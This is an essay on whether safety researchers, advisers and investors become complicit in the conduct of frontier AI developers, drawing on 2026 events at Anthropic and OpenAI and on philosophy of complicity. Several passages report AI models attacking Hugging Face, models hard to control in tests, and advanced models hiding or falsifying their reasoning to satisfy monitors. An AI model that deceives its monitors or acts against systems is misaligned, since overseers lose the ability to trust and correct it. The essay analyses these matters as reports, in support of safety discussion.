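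The resignation had a large effect on public debate. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to act. Azeem Azhar, an investor, wrote that if Anthropic was honest, it would have to disclose the risk of extinction to people buying its shares. The resignation gave Sanders and Trahan an occasion to speak, but Trahan had already introduced a bill of her own and Sanders was probably already preparing his.

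There is no sign that he changed what Anthropic trained. The company had paused a week earlier, and it kept preparing to list on the stock market.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain further.

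Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring, and the three said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

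Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about secrets, and a safety researcher can break them like anybody else. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, insiders' power is limited, because much of their influence comes from telling outsiders what they know, and their employer decides how much they may tell.

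The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations, including rules for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. OpenAI had made the promise before it dismissed the researchers, so it might have kept it anyway, though their letter may have made the promise harder to break.

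### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November many employees at the two companies doubted that their employers could safely release their strongest models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

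Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is right, since the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Mills also reports that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them, which may weaken safety staff in future. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because researchers caught it misbehaving. If a later model conceals the same behaviour, Priya may have strong suspicions but no test result to show her managers, who will find a suspicion much easier to overrule.

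The Associated Press reported a more substantial delay on 1 December, saying that Anthropic was putting off the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards (*Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each day of delay lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the invented figure used earlier for the 2017 grant, six weeks would lower it by 0.042 points and save about 3.4 million lives in expectation. But that assumes the whole industry slows down by six weeks. If OpenAI and Google carry on as before, the gain could be much smaller or zero.

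### How much insiders changed

The episodes fall into three groups, although some of the placings are uncertain.

| Effect | Episode | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decision | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model might have been a bad product anyway |
| Changed decision | Training pauses in August and September | Break-ins and public pressure may have been enough |
| Changed decision | Anthropic's six-week delay | It is unclear who pressed for it |
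| Changed public debate | The July letter | OpenAI adopted the idea, but no government has built the means to slow down |
| Changed public debate | Coxon's resignation, with Hubinger's and Marks's agreement | Politicians were already preparing bills |
| Changed public debate | The three dismissals | Outside assessors arrived afterwards, but OpenAI had already promised them |
| Changed public debate | November reports of staff fears | They may yet affect releases |
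| No visible effect on safety | Open Philanthropy's board seat | Board discussions are private |
| No visible effect on safety | The attempt to remove Altman | The directors did not say that safety was the reason |
| No visible effect on safety | The superalignment team's promised computing power | The team may have achieved something with what it got |
| No visible effect on safety | Anthropic's pledge to halt | It may have influenced decisions before its removal |

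The public record misses quiet successes, as defenders of insiders rightly point out. If a researcher persuades a manager to postpone a risky test, nobody reports it, and a disaster that does not happen leaves no trace. But quiet failures are just as hard to see. For every researcher who won an argument privately, several may have lost one and said nothing, because they wanted to keep their jobs or had signed confidentiality agreements. The hidden cases are therefore a reason to be less certain in both directions, and they do not show that insiders have more influence than the public record suggests.

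Safety-minded insiders can sometimes stop a release when they test models against a standard that the company has agreed to apply. Those who join hoping to change a developer's whole strategy have a much weaker record, even when they have a seat on the board.

### Staying and leaving

Most of the changes to developers' decisions came from safety-minded insiders who stayed. Only someone inside could have tested GPT-6.1 Astra before its release or designed the new monitoring. Leaving drew more public attention. Coxon reached more people in one night than most safety researchers will in their careers, and when Leike resigned in 2024, he told the public about a promise he had been unable to get OpenAI to keep. But a person can resign only once, and afterwards knows less each month about what the company is doing.

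Coxon's case worked so well because some people left and others stayed. Readers might have dismissed him as one unhappy employee if Hubinger and Marks had not confirmed what he said about the danger, and they might never have written so bluntly if he had not resigned. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic at about the same time, was also writing for the colleagues who remained and could still change what the company does.

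Leaving can also make matters worse. The Amodeis left OpenAI partly over safety and founded Anthropic, which has probably influenced the industry more than any employee who stayed. Some of that influence was good, but their departure also gave OpenAI a powerful competitor. Leike moved to Anthropic too, so a competing developer gained the safety researcher OpenAI lost.

Employees won their biggest victory over a developer's leaders by threatening to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to bring back Altman within five days, against the wishes of directors who distrusted him, because the company could not have replaced nearly its entire workforce. Safety-minded employees have never tried anything similar. The 1,300 people who signed the July letter did not say what they would do if nothing changed, and because they were spread over several large companies, a walkout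 would have hurt each company less.

A smaller group could still make a credible threat if its members were hard to replace. Priya and her team might agree to resign if they found a particular result and the company released the model anyway, and tell their managers in advance. The threat might fail, and the company would then lose the people most likely to notice the next problem. But her managers would know that they would lose more than one researcher if they ignored her results.

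## Can lending credibility to a developer make an expert complicit?

An expert can be complicit in what an AI developer does just by making it look trustworthy, if other people might act on that impression. A reputation for safety probably helps developers recruit. There is much less evidence that it weakens public support for regulation, and nobody seems to have tested how one respected expert's backing affects a developer.

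Legitimation means making a developer appear more trustworthy or acceptable by associating with it. Suppose Hana, a professor known for her warnings about AI, agrees to advise a frontier developer and says publicly that its staff take safety seriously. Her critics might fear the following sequence:

1. Hana joins, advises or praises the company.
2. Engineers, investors, legislators or the public infer that it is careful.
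3. They help it more or resist it less. An engineer takes a job there, for example, or a senator drops a bill.
4. The company builds dangerous models sooner or under weaker rules.

Anyone can see that Hana has joined, and a company with more engineers and fewer legal limits will probably move faster. But it takes evidence to show whether her presence makes people think the company is careful, and whether they then treat it differently.

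Raising trust in a company is harmless if the company deserves it. Remmelt Ellen, who thinks safety research at developers does more harm than good, argues that it usually improves a company's reputation for safety more than its actual safety. One critic replied that investors and regulators can hardly tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so another good researcher would not change their opinion much. The critic added that a team monitoring dangerous abilities might make its company look less safe by reporting what it found. The critic's first point applies to an unknown researcher but not to Hana, because legislators may well have heard of her.

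### Ethics-washing and safety-washing

Critics of technology companies made similar complaints before safety-motivated people became prominent in the industry. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics-washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. One of its examples is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members and many members from industry. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped draft the group's "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, industry representatives objected and the published guidelines dropped the term. He complained publicly in 2019, although he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

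Metzinger's presence may have made the guidelines look more independent than they were. But the guidelines did not stop the European Union from adopting a binding AI law in 2024.

Experts can mislead the public without anyone lying. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) points out that companies choose which experts to fund and whose ideas to promote. Suppose ten experts inspect a developer, only three are impressed, and the company invites those three to advise it. All three are sincere, but the public hears only praise, even though most of the experts were unimpressed.

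*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. This suggests that Hana can test for it by asking whether her advice can ever stop the company from doing something it wants to do. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety work sometimes passes this test.

Safety-washing is the same practice with safety in place of ethics. Ren and colleagues call one form of it "safety by association", in which people assume that research helps with safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, whether or not it does.

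After Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accused the company of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". The institute reproduces her remarks in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, hiring more people like Hana would make the company look safer without addressing those present harms.

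### Recruits and investors

A reputation for safety most clearly helps a developer with recruitment. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation and resigned that September. Some of OpenAI's early researchers turned down larger offers elsewhere, partly because of its mission. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says a better reputation for safety will "probably" attract the best staff and the most customers, but it does not test this.

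A company's reputation also depends on its research, its promises and its founders, so we cannot infer from Coxon's choice how much any one expert's name contributes. A company that recruits people because they care about safety may also lose them for that reason, as Anthropic lost Coxon.

Outsiders can also add to a developer's credibility. Ellen once complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support and product management, under AI safety. The board described its jobs as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering post, but Ellen thought little else had changed. A reader who knew nothing about these companies could reasonably have taken such a listing as a recommendation of the company as well as the job.

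Anthropic has also mentioned safety expertise when raising money. The cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document offering its shares to the public, describes a trust that can choose most of the company's directors. The company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in it and to be experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees can together overrule it. An investor who thought safety experts would control Anthropic would therefore be mistaken.

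In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that some people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). That would be the opposite of what Hana's critics fear. But companies list unlikely dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is only weak evidence.

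In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about limits on customers and had little to do with who worked at Anthropic, but it is a reason to doubt that looking careful always makes a government friendlier.

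Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, ten weeks after Coxon's warning. We can't tell whether the safety experts helped attract them, because they had many other reasons to buy, such as the company's revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone.

### The public and legislators

A developer has good reason to want an independent expert's approval. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. But Hana may lose some of that trust when she starts working for a company, and the survey did not ask about experts in her position.

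Majorities also favour independent expert testing, according to Gallup. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred it to testing by the companies themselves or directly by the government. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company's internal work on responsible AI does not automatically earn public trust, because outsiders cannot verify it. Hana might therefore come closer to what people want by assessing the developer from outside.

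Two experiments tested what makes people think well of an AI company. In one, reported in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), people rated imaginary companies that differed in five ways. Trust depended most on whether a company was transparent and whether it understood its effect on society and listened to feedback. Following outside standards also helped. None of the companies had a safety team or a famous adviser, so the experiment didn't test whether either increases trust.

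In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working for a company whose best model had feelings. About 34% of the public opposed the project when told nothing more, compared with about 60% of those told that the company had no safeguards against the model suffering. So people care whether a company takes precautions, at least in this unusual case. But Hana's presence is not itself a precaution, and they might not treat it as one.

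The best evidence on whether trust in a company weakens resistance to it comes from other industries. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, people who read about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste thought the company more moral and credible. But reading about the promises had no significant effect on their support for a bottle-return law, and it did not make Coca-Cola better at persuading them to support or oppose the law.

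The second experiment was closer to Hana's case because it included a reputable outside organisation. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, backed by the environmental charity Friends of the Earth, to protect bees from certain insecticides. Participants' support for regulating the insecticides rose by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues found signs of two opposing effects. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to fight the rules, which was associated with more support for them, but they also thought companies were already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

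An earlier study, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), found that modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less likely to seek strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. When Kim and colleagues repeated a version of this test, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop in support for regulation of less than two points among people who had understood what they read.

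If AI is similar, Hana's praise for one developer would hardly affect public support for regulation. A joint promise by all the leading developers, backed by respected experts, might reduce that support a little. Survey results differ on whether trust in companies is linked to support for regulating AI. In the seven countries studied for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who thought AI was very risky were more likely to support regulating it, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also linked fear of AI to support for regulation, but found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. People who already dislike regulation may find companies easier to trust, so this does not prove that trust weakens support.

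Hana could still weaken support for regulation by making AI itself seem less dangerous, but she is unlikely to do so if she keeps saying that AI might kill everyone.

Legislators are harder to study because companies often lobby them in private. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible to regulators. One senator's trust in Hana could matter more than a small change in the polls, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

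### An endorsement nobody noticed

Suppose Hana posts her praise for the company on her website and nobody reads it. Whether she is complicit depends on whether complicity requires at least the possibility of an effect.

On the causal view, an endorsement is complicity only if it contributes to the wrong or could do so. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin do not count forgiving wrongdoers or keeping company with them as complicity unless it contributes. They would probably still count Hana as complicit, because an undecided engineer could have found her website. John Gardner requires an actual effect, so for him she only tried to contribute and failed.

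On the expressive view, associating with wrongdoers can be wrong in itself because it condones what they do. Imagine a poet who accepts a medal from a dictator at a private dinner. Her acceptance does nothing to keep him in power, and nobody else hears about it. The dictator's prisoners could still resent it if they found out, because she treated the man who was torturing them as fit to honour her. Hana's unread praise might be wrong in the same way if the company is gambling with other people's lives.

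Someone who holds the causal view can agree that the poet behaved badly but deny that she was complicit in torture. I think this is right. She may owe the prisoners an apology, but she had no part in what the dictator did to them. The expressive view gives a reason not to praise a reckless company, but it does not make Hana partly to blame for the company's risks if her praise could not have affected them.

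It is also hard to say what someone condones by taking a job. Accepting a dictator's medal has a fairly clear meaning, but joining an AI company can signal approval or an attempt to limit the damage. If the meaning depends on Hana's intentions, she can avoid condoning anything just by having good ones. If it depends on how observers would interpret her choice, she may condone things she has spent years opposing.

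| What happens | Causal view | Expressive view |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads Hana's praise and joins the company | Complicit if the company is doing wrong | Wrong if the praise condones what the company does |
| She publishes it but nobody reads it | Complicit for Lepora and Goodin, but not for Gardner | Still wrong if it condones what the company does |
| She writes it in a diary and locks it away | Not complicit | Doubtful, because she has hardly associated herself with anyone |
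| She also publishes sincere criticism, but the engineer sees only the praise | Still complicit, though perhaps less to blame | Probably not wrong, because she did not condone the bad conduct |

The last row matters for experts who add a public disclaimer. A sincere disclaimer can clear Hana on the expressive view even if nobody reads it, but on the causal view it has to reach the people her praise would otherwise mislead.

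### When a disclaimer fails

Joe Carlsmith worried that moving to Anthropic would signal more approval than he felt, so he published a long account of what his decision did and did not endorse. He accepted that the move signalled something, since he would have felt less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. But he did not endorse everything the company had done. He believed he was much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. He did not intend to defend Anthropic's conduct or to speak out every time he disagreed with it.

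He also agreed with his new employer, Anthropic, that it must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. This is a better disclaimer than the usual "opinions are my own", because readers learn where he disagrees with the company and what he is free to tell them.

Even a good disclaimer reaches fewer people than the news it corrects. Suppose 50 engineers apply to a company because they hear that Hana has joined. If a fifth of them read her disclaimer and half of those change their minds, 45 still apply. An investor who reads about AI safety expertise on the cover of a share offering is even less likely to look up what each expert thinks.

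People may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate statement. Hana might say that her company is more careful than its rivals, and a legislator might take her to mean that it is careful enough. If she says that the company could help cause human extinction, he may wonder why she works there and decide that she does not mean it.

A developer can even benefit from an employee's criticism. The State of AI argues that Anthropic's willingness to talk about existential risk has been part of its brand as the safety-conscious developer. If so, an employee who says frightening things about Anthropic may make it look honest, and so attract the people she meant to warn. She can reduce this risk by criticising particular decisions, because such criticism is harder to turn into advertising than expressions of a general fear of superintelligence.

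Some readers of Carlsmith's statement asked whether Anthropic told policymakers the same things. This is a good test, because a legislator is more likely to meet the company's lobbyists than to read an employee's essay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic considerably plays down the danger in its share offering. Before joining, Hana could ask permission to give legislators her own opinion directly, and refuse the job if the company says no.

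Disclaimers also go out of date. Carlsmith published his in November 2025, three months before Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt. An expert who stays after a change like that needs to say whether she accepts it, or people may take her silence for approval.

### Warnings from inside

Hana might argue that joining will make her more believable if she later has to warn the public. Coxon's resignation gives this some support. Fears about human extinction "broke containment" that week, in the words of Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), and even the singer Sheryl Crow joined the discussion. The fears were not new, as Nolan pointed out. The difference was that the people now voicing them worked on the technology, and some were staying at the company.

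Working for a developer does not always make a person's warnings more believable, because many people think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive. A warning is harder to dismiss when giving it goes against the speaker's interests, as when Coxon gave up his job.

The company can respond to the warning by citing the work of the people who gave it. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic pointed to its safeguards and safety research, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The work of Evan Hubinger's team may therefore have reassured some of the people he had just alarmed.

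Hana also lends the company credibility from the day she joins, but she might never give the warning. If she wants the warning to count in her favour, she should decide early what would make her speak out, and avoid any agreement that would stop her.

### Should people stigmatise AI company staff?

Some critics think that treating developers' employees as respectable colleagues legitimises the developers. In an online debate among people worried about AI, one participant called for stigmatising and ostracising everyone who works in the industry, funds it or defends it, including safety staff, whose work the participant regarded as public relations. The participant argued that people who say a company may kill everyone's children, but stay friends with its employees, will not seem to believe what they are saying. The participant wanted to welcome back anyone who left and told the public what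 they had seen.

Others agreed that the work was gravely wrong but objected to calling the workers evil. They argued that people can do terrible things in one job that they would never do in another, that a false accusation of evil is hard to take back, and that such an accusation makes it harder for the workers to change their minds gradually. The first participant replied that a decade of friendly conversation had not worked, and that high pay was helping employees ignore their consciences.

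An alignment researcher at OpenAI found the discussion repellent, particularly its turn to Adolf Eichmann. Much of the researcher's extended family had been killed in the Holocaust. The researcher thought that stigma would not work, that radicals often delay the causes they support, and that such comparisons made talking to the critics less appealing. Another participant replied that anyone who takes the danger seriously can hardly avoid concluding that developers' staff are taking part in a historic atrocity, but said they respected employees who understood how much harm their mistakes could do.

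Stigma could reduce legitimation, since Hana would have less credibility to lend if joining a developer damaged her own reputation. But it would mostly affect people who care what the critics think. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and 900 other employees, and pressure from the AI safety community drives away 40% of the first group and 2% of the second. The developer loses 58 people, 40 of whom were trying to make its models safe. This is an improvement only if those 40 were doing more for its reputation than for its safety. If the wider public also stigmatized the developer, as it does tobacco companies, many more of the other 900 might leave.

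Critics can avoid some of these problems by blaming people for particular acts. If Hana praised a safety promise and said nothing when the company broke it, critics can ask her to explain herself or withdraw her praise. She can act on that criticism, but if they call her evil, she will probably stop listening.

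## Does owning shares in a developer make an investor complicit?

Buying new shares in a developer can make an investor complicit in what the developer does, because the developer gets the money. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the developer no money directly, and selling them later does it almost no harm. But any shareholder may profit from the developer's wrongdoing, and a shareholder who works on safety has a financial reason to underestimate the danger.

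### Where the money goes

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion in all, when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The original offering, priced two days before the sale closed, was for 980 million shares worth about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026), but the banks running the sale used an option to buy more. Anthropic issued 98% of the shares itself and received $91.6 billion. The other $2 billion went to existing shareholders and is about what the seven founders made by selling some of their shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies also bought $26 billion of new shares privately.

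Suppose Grace bought $10,000 of shares in the offering, and Noor bought $10,000 worth on the stock exchange a week later. About $9,800 of Grace's money went to Anthropic, before fees, while Noor's went to whoever sold her the shares. Grace helped fund the company's work, as Jaan Tallinn and FTX did when they invested early, but Noor did not.

Grace's money probably made less difference than theirs, even dollar for dollar. In 2021, Anthropic needed investors' money to build large models at all. Before the offering, according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, so it will probably use Grace's money too.

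### What selling does

Noor can still affect Anthropic through its share price. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) explain how this works in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. When shareholders want to sell, they have to lower the price until someone else will buy. A company with cheaper shares must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. Its cost of capital, the return investors expect for funding it, therefore rises, and some projects are no longer worth doing.

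According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), the effect of avoiding certain companies' shares depends on how much of investors' money avoids them, how large a part of the economy the companies are, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. Suppose AI developers make up 1% of the stock market, and investors with a tenth of all the money refuse to own them. The other investors must then keep 1.11% of their money in developers instead of 1%. They won't need much of a discount to do that, especially if developers' shares rise and fall with the rest of their investments.

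In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors had raised the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by less than 0.01 percentage points. Using a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors raised the estimate to only 0.08 points. For a developer planning a $10 billion data centre, that would mean the project had to earn another $8 million a year, which would hardly ever change the decision to build. Berk and van Binsbergen also studied companies whose ethical status had changed and found no detectable effect on their cost of capital.

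A well-known investor might do more by changing what other people expect. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) describes a model in which investors value a fossil fuel company less if they expect a strict climate policy. In that model, divestment can matter a great deal if enough investors come to expect such a policy. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had sold their Anthropic shares and explained that they expected governments to ban superintelligence, other investors might have taken that seriously, but nobody would notice if Noor sold hers.

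If selling her shares would do Anthropic almost no harm, Noor also does almost nothing for it by keeping them. John Gardner's theory requires an accomplice to make a difference, so on that theory she is barely complicit, if at all. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin might call her complicit, but they would give her a very low score for contribution.

### Profiting without contributing

Even Ruth, who has never had anything to do with an AI company, may own Anthropic shares through her pension. If Anthropic is wrongly endangering people and her pension grows as a result, she might owe those people something even though she did not contribute to the danger.

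The political theorist Daniel Butt has argued that innocent people who benefit from a wrong can have duties to its victims. Suppose a factory illegally dumps waste in a river and ruins the fishermen downstream. You own a fish farm in the next valley, and your sales double because the fishermen have nothing to sell. On Butt's view, if you sincerely condemn the dumping, you can't be content to keep the extra profit while the fishermen go without, and you should give them some of it.

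The main objection is that your gain was just good luck. Another fish farmer might have made the same extra money because her biggest competitor retired. You are as innocent as she is, and no richer, so it seems arbitrary that the fishermen have a claim on you and not on her. If they need help, everyone who can afford it should help them. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider imagined you coming home to find that someone with a grudge against your neighbour had tricked the neighbour's builders into paving your drive instead. You have gained at your neighbour's expense, but Fullinwider thought you would not owe him the cost.

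This is a good defence for Ruth, who never chose the shares. It is less convincing for Noor if she thought Anthropic was reckless and bought its shares because she expected the recklessness to be profitable. She would then be like a fish farmer who hears about the dumping in advance and digs a bigger pond. Digging the bigger pond is callous towards the fishermen and gives the farmer a reason to share the profit with them, but it doesn't contribute to the dumping.

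It is harder to work out what an AI shareholder like Noor would owe. The people at risk have not yet lost anything that she now has, and some of her profit comes from customers who paid for a useful product. Suppose her shares doubled in value but would have risen by 70% if Anthropic had developed AI at a safe pace. Only the other 30 percentage points would come from the unsafe pace, and in practice nobody could calculate that figure. The victims are also everyone alive, including Noor, so there is no obvious person to repay.

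An investor could still share her gains widely. Doing so would also affect whether the company does wrong, since an imposed risk is easier to justify when the people exposed to it get a fair share of the benefits. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a fund that might give to charities or pay people directly. The promise needed shareholders' approval, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. At the offering price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion, or a little over $9 for each person alive, which few people would accept in exchange for even a 1-in-1,000 chance of being killed.

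### Charities that depend on Anthropic

The founders' pledge of 80% of their shares is larger than the fund. It was worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed to all its causes since 2014. Other employees have also promised shares. Fortune (2026) reported in January that these could be worth billions, when Anthropic was worth less than a quarter of its value at the listing.

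Anthropic matches its employees' donations with its own shares. According to an employee's comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay about joining the company, relatively early staff get a 3:1 match on up to half of their equity, and later staff get a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. Anthropic advertised the 3:1 match in job postings in 2022 and seems to have switched to the lower rate for people who joined from 2025 onward. Pollard confirms that the company matches donations but does not give the rates.

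An early employee with $10 million in shares can therefore give away $5 million and have charities receive $20 million. A later employee with the same amount can give $2.5 million and have charities receive $5 million. Other shareholders bear the cost because the extra shares reduce the fraction of the company each of them owns. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic told prospective investors about a non-cash expense for this giving.

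Some of this money will probably go to AI safety groups, whose funding would then depend on a developer's share price. That price can change quickly. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported nine days later that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion, a third less than at the offering price. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a charity that hires now in expectation of these gifts is taking a considerable risk.

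Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. The movement lost one of its biggest funders when FTX collapsed in 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But Coefficient Giving also has close ties to Anthropic through Moskovitz and Tuna, so even if a safety group has several donors, they may all lose money at the same time.

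Dependence could also affect what safety groups are willing to say. Suppose a think tank gets 60% of its income from Anthropic's shareholders and is deciding whether to support a law that would halve the share price. If donations fall in proportion, the law would cut the think tank's income by 30%. Its researchers might support the law anyway, but they would have the same conflict of interest as an Anthropic employee. The think tank can protect the gifts it has already received by selling donated shares immediately, but it cannot protect next year's gifts this way.

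Donors may also find it hard to use their wealth to support laws that would restrain developers. Anthropic has said its public benefit fund will not spend any of its shares on lobbying or political giving. American charities can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. One Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge of half their shares to such charities, later thought the pledge might have been a mistake, because political giving could be more valuable than the tax savings and the matching donation.

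### Should safety staff refuse shares?

One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why he felt comfortable taking shares when his job was to help write Claude's constitution. The reader thought someone in that position should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training or a release would be unsafe.

Suppose Priya, the safety researcher, joined early and has $10 million in shares, half of which she has pledged to charity. She finds a fault in a new model. If she reports it, the company will delay the release and the share price will fall by 5%. She would lose $250,000 on the shares she is keeping, and the charities would lose $1 million, including the three-to-one match. Pledging the shares does not remove her conflict of interest, and if she cares more about the charities than about her own wealth, the match makes it worse.

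An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that the shares had little effect on their decisions. They said the share price did not come to mind when they argued internally for something that would be commercially costly. They thought they were far more biased by their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and their fear of hurting people's feelings. Another participant answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably remain unconvinced.

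The reader who had raised the question made a stronger point about uncertainty. Hardly anybody would think about their shares if a model were plainly about to kill everyone, but researchers usually have to interpret ambiguous results, and even honest people tend to prefer the convenient interpretation. This is one reason judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own. Priya's friendships may bias her more than her money does, but that is no reason to add a financial bias.

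The case for accepting the shares is that the money could do a great deal of good. If Priya refuses hers, Anthropic's other shareholders keep the $10 million, and the charities lose $20 million. Suppose a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000. The $20 million would then save 4,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, an increase of one in two million in the chance of extinction would cost as many lives in expectation:

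8,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 4,000.

Whether Priya should take the shares depends on her influence at the company. If she is an accountant at Anthropic, she has almost no effect on which models it releases, so she should probably take the shares if she would give the money away. But if she helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release, even a very slight bias from owning shares could do more harm than her donations do good.

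Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for the time being, though he took the conflict of interest seriously and said he might give up the shares later. He thought that many people who share effective altruism's aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees accepted theirs, depending on how much those employees donated and to whom. Besides his charitable reasons, he acknowledged wanting financial security, the freedom to pay for his own projects, and money to help his family.

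He pointed out that if safety staff were asked to give up their shares, a researcher who cared about both safety and money might take a capabilities job instead, because shares are a large part of the pay at these companies. A developer could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash. They would still depend on the company for their salaries, but they would no longer lose a lot of money when the share price fell. A young company may not have enough cash to do this, but Anthropic now does.

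People in the discussion also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a warning more credible. Inside the company, Priya could tell her colleagues that a delay would be bad for her shares as well as theirs, and that they should delay anyway. Outsiders who suspect that talk of extinction is marketing may be more likely to believe her if she owns no shares.

### Keeping the shares or selling them

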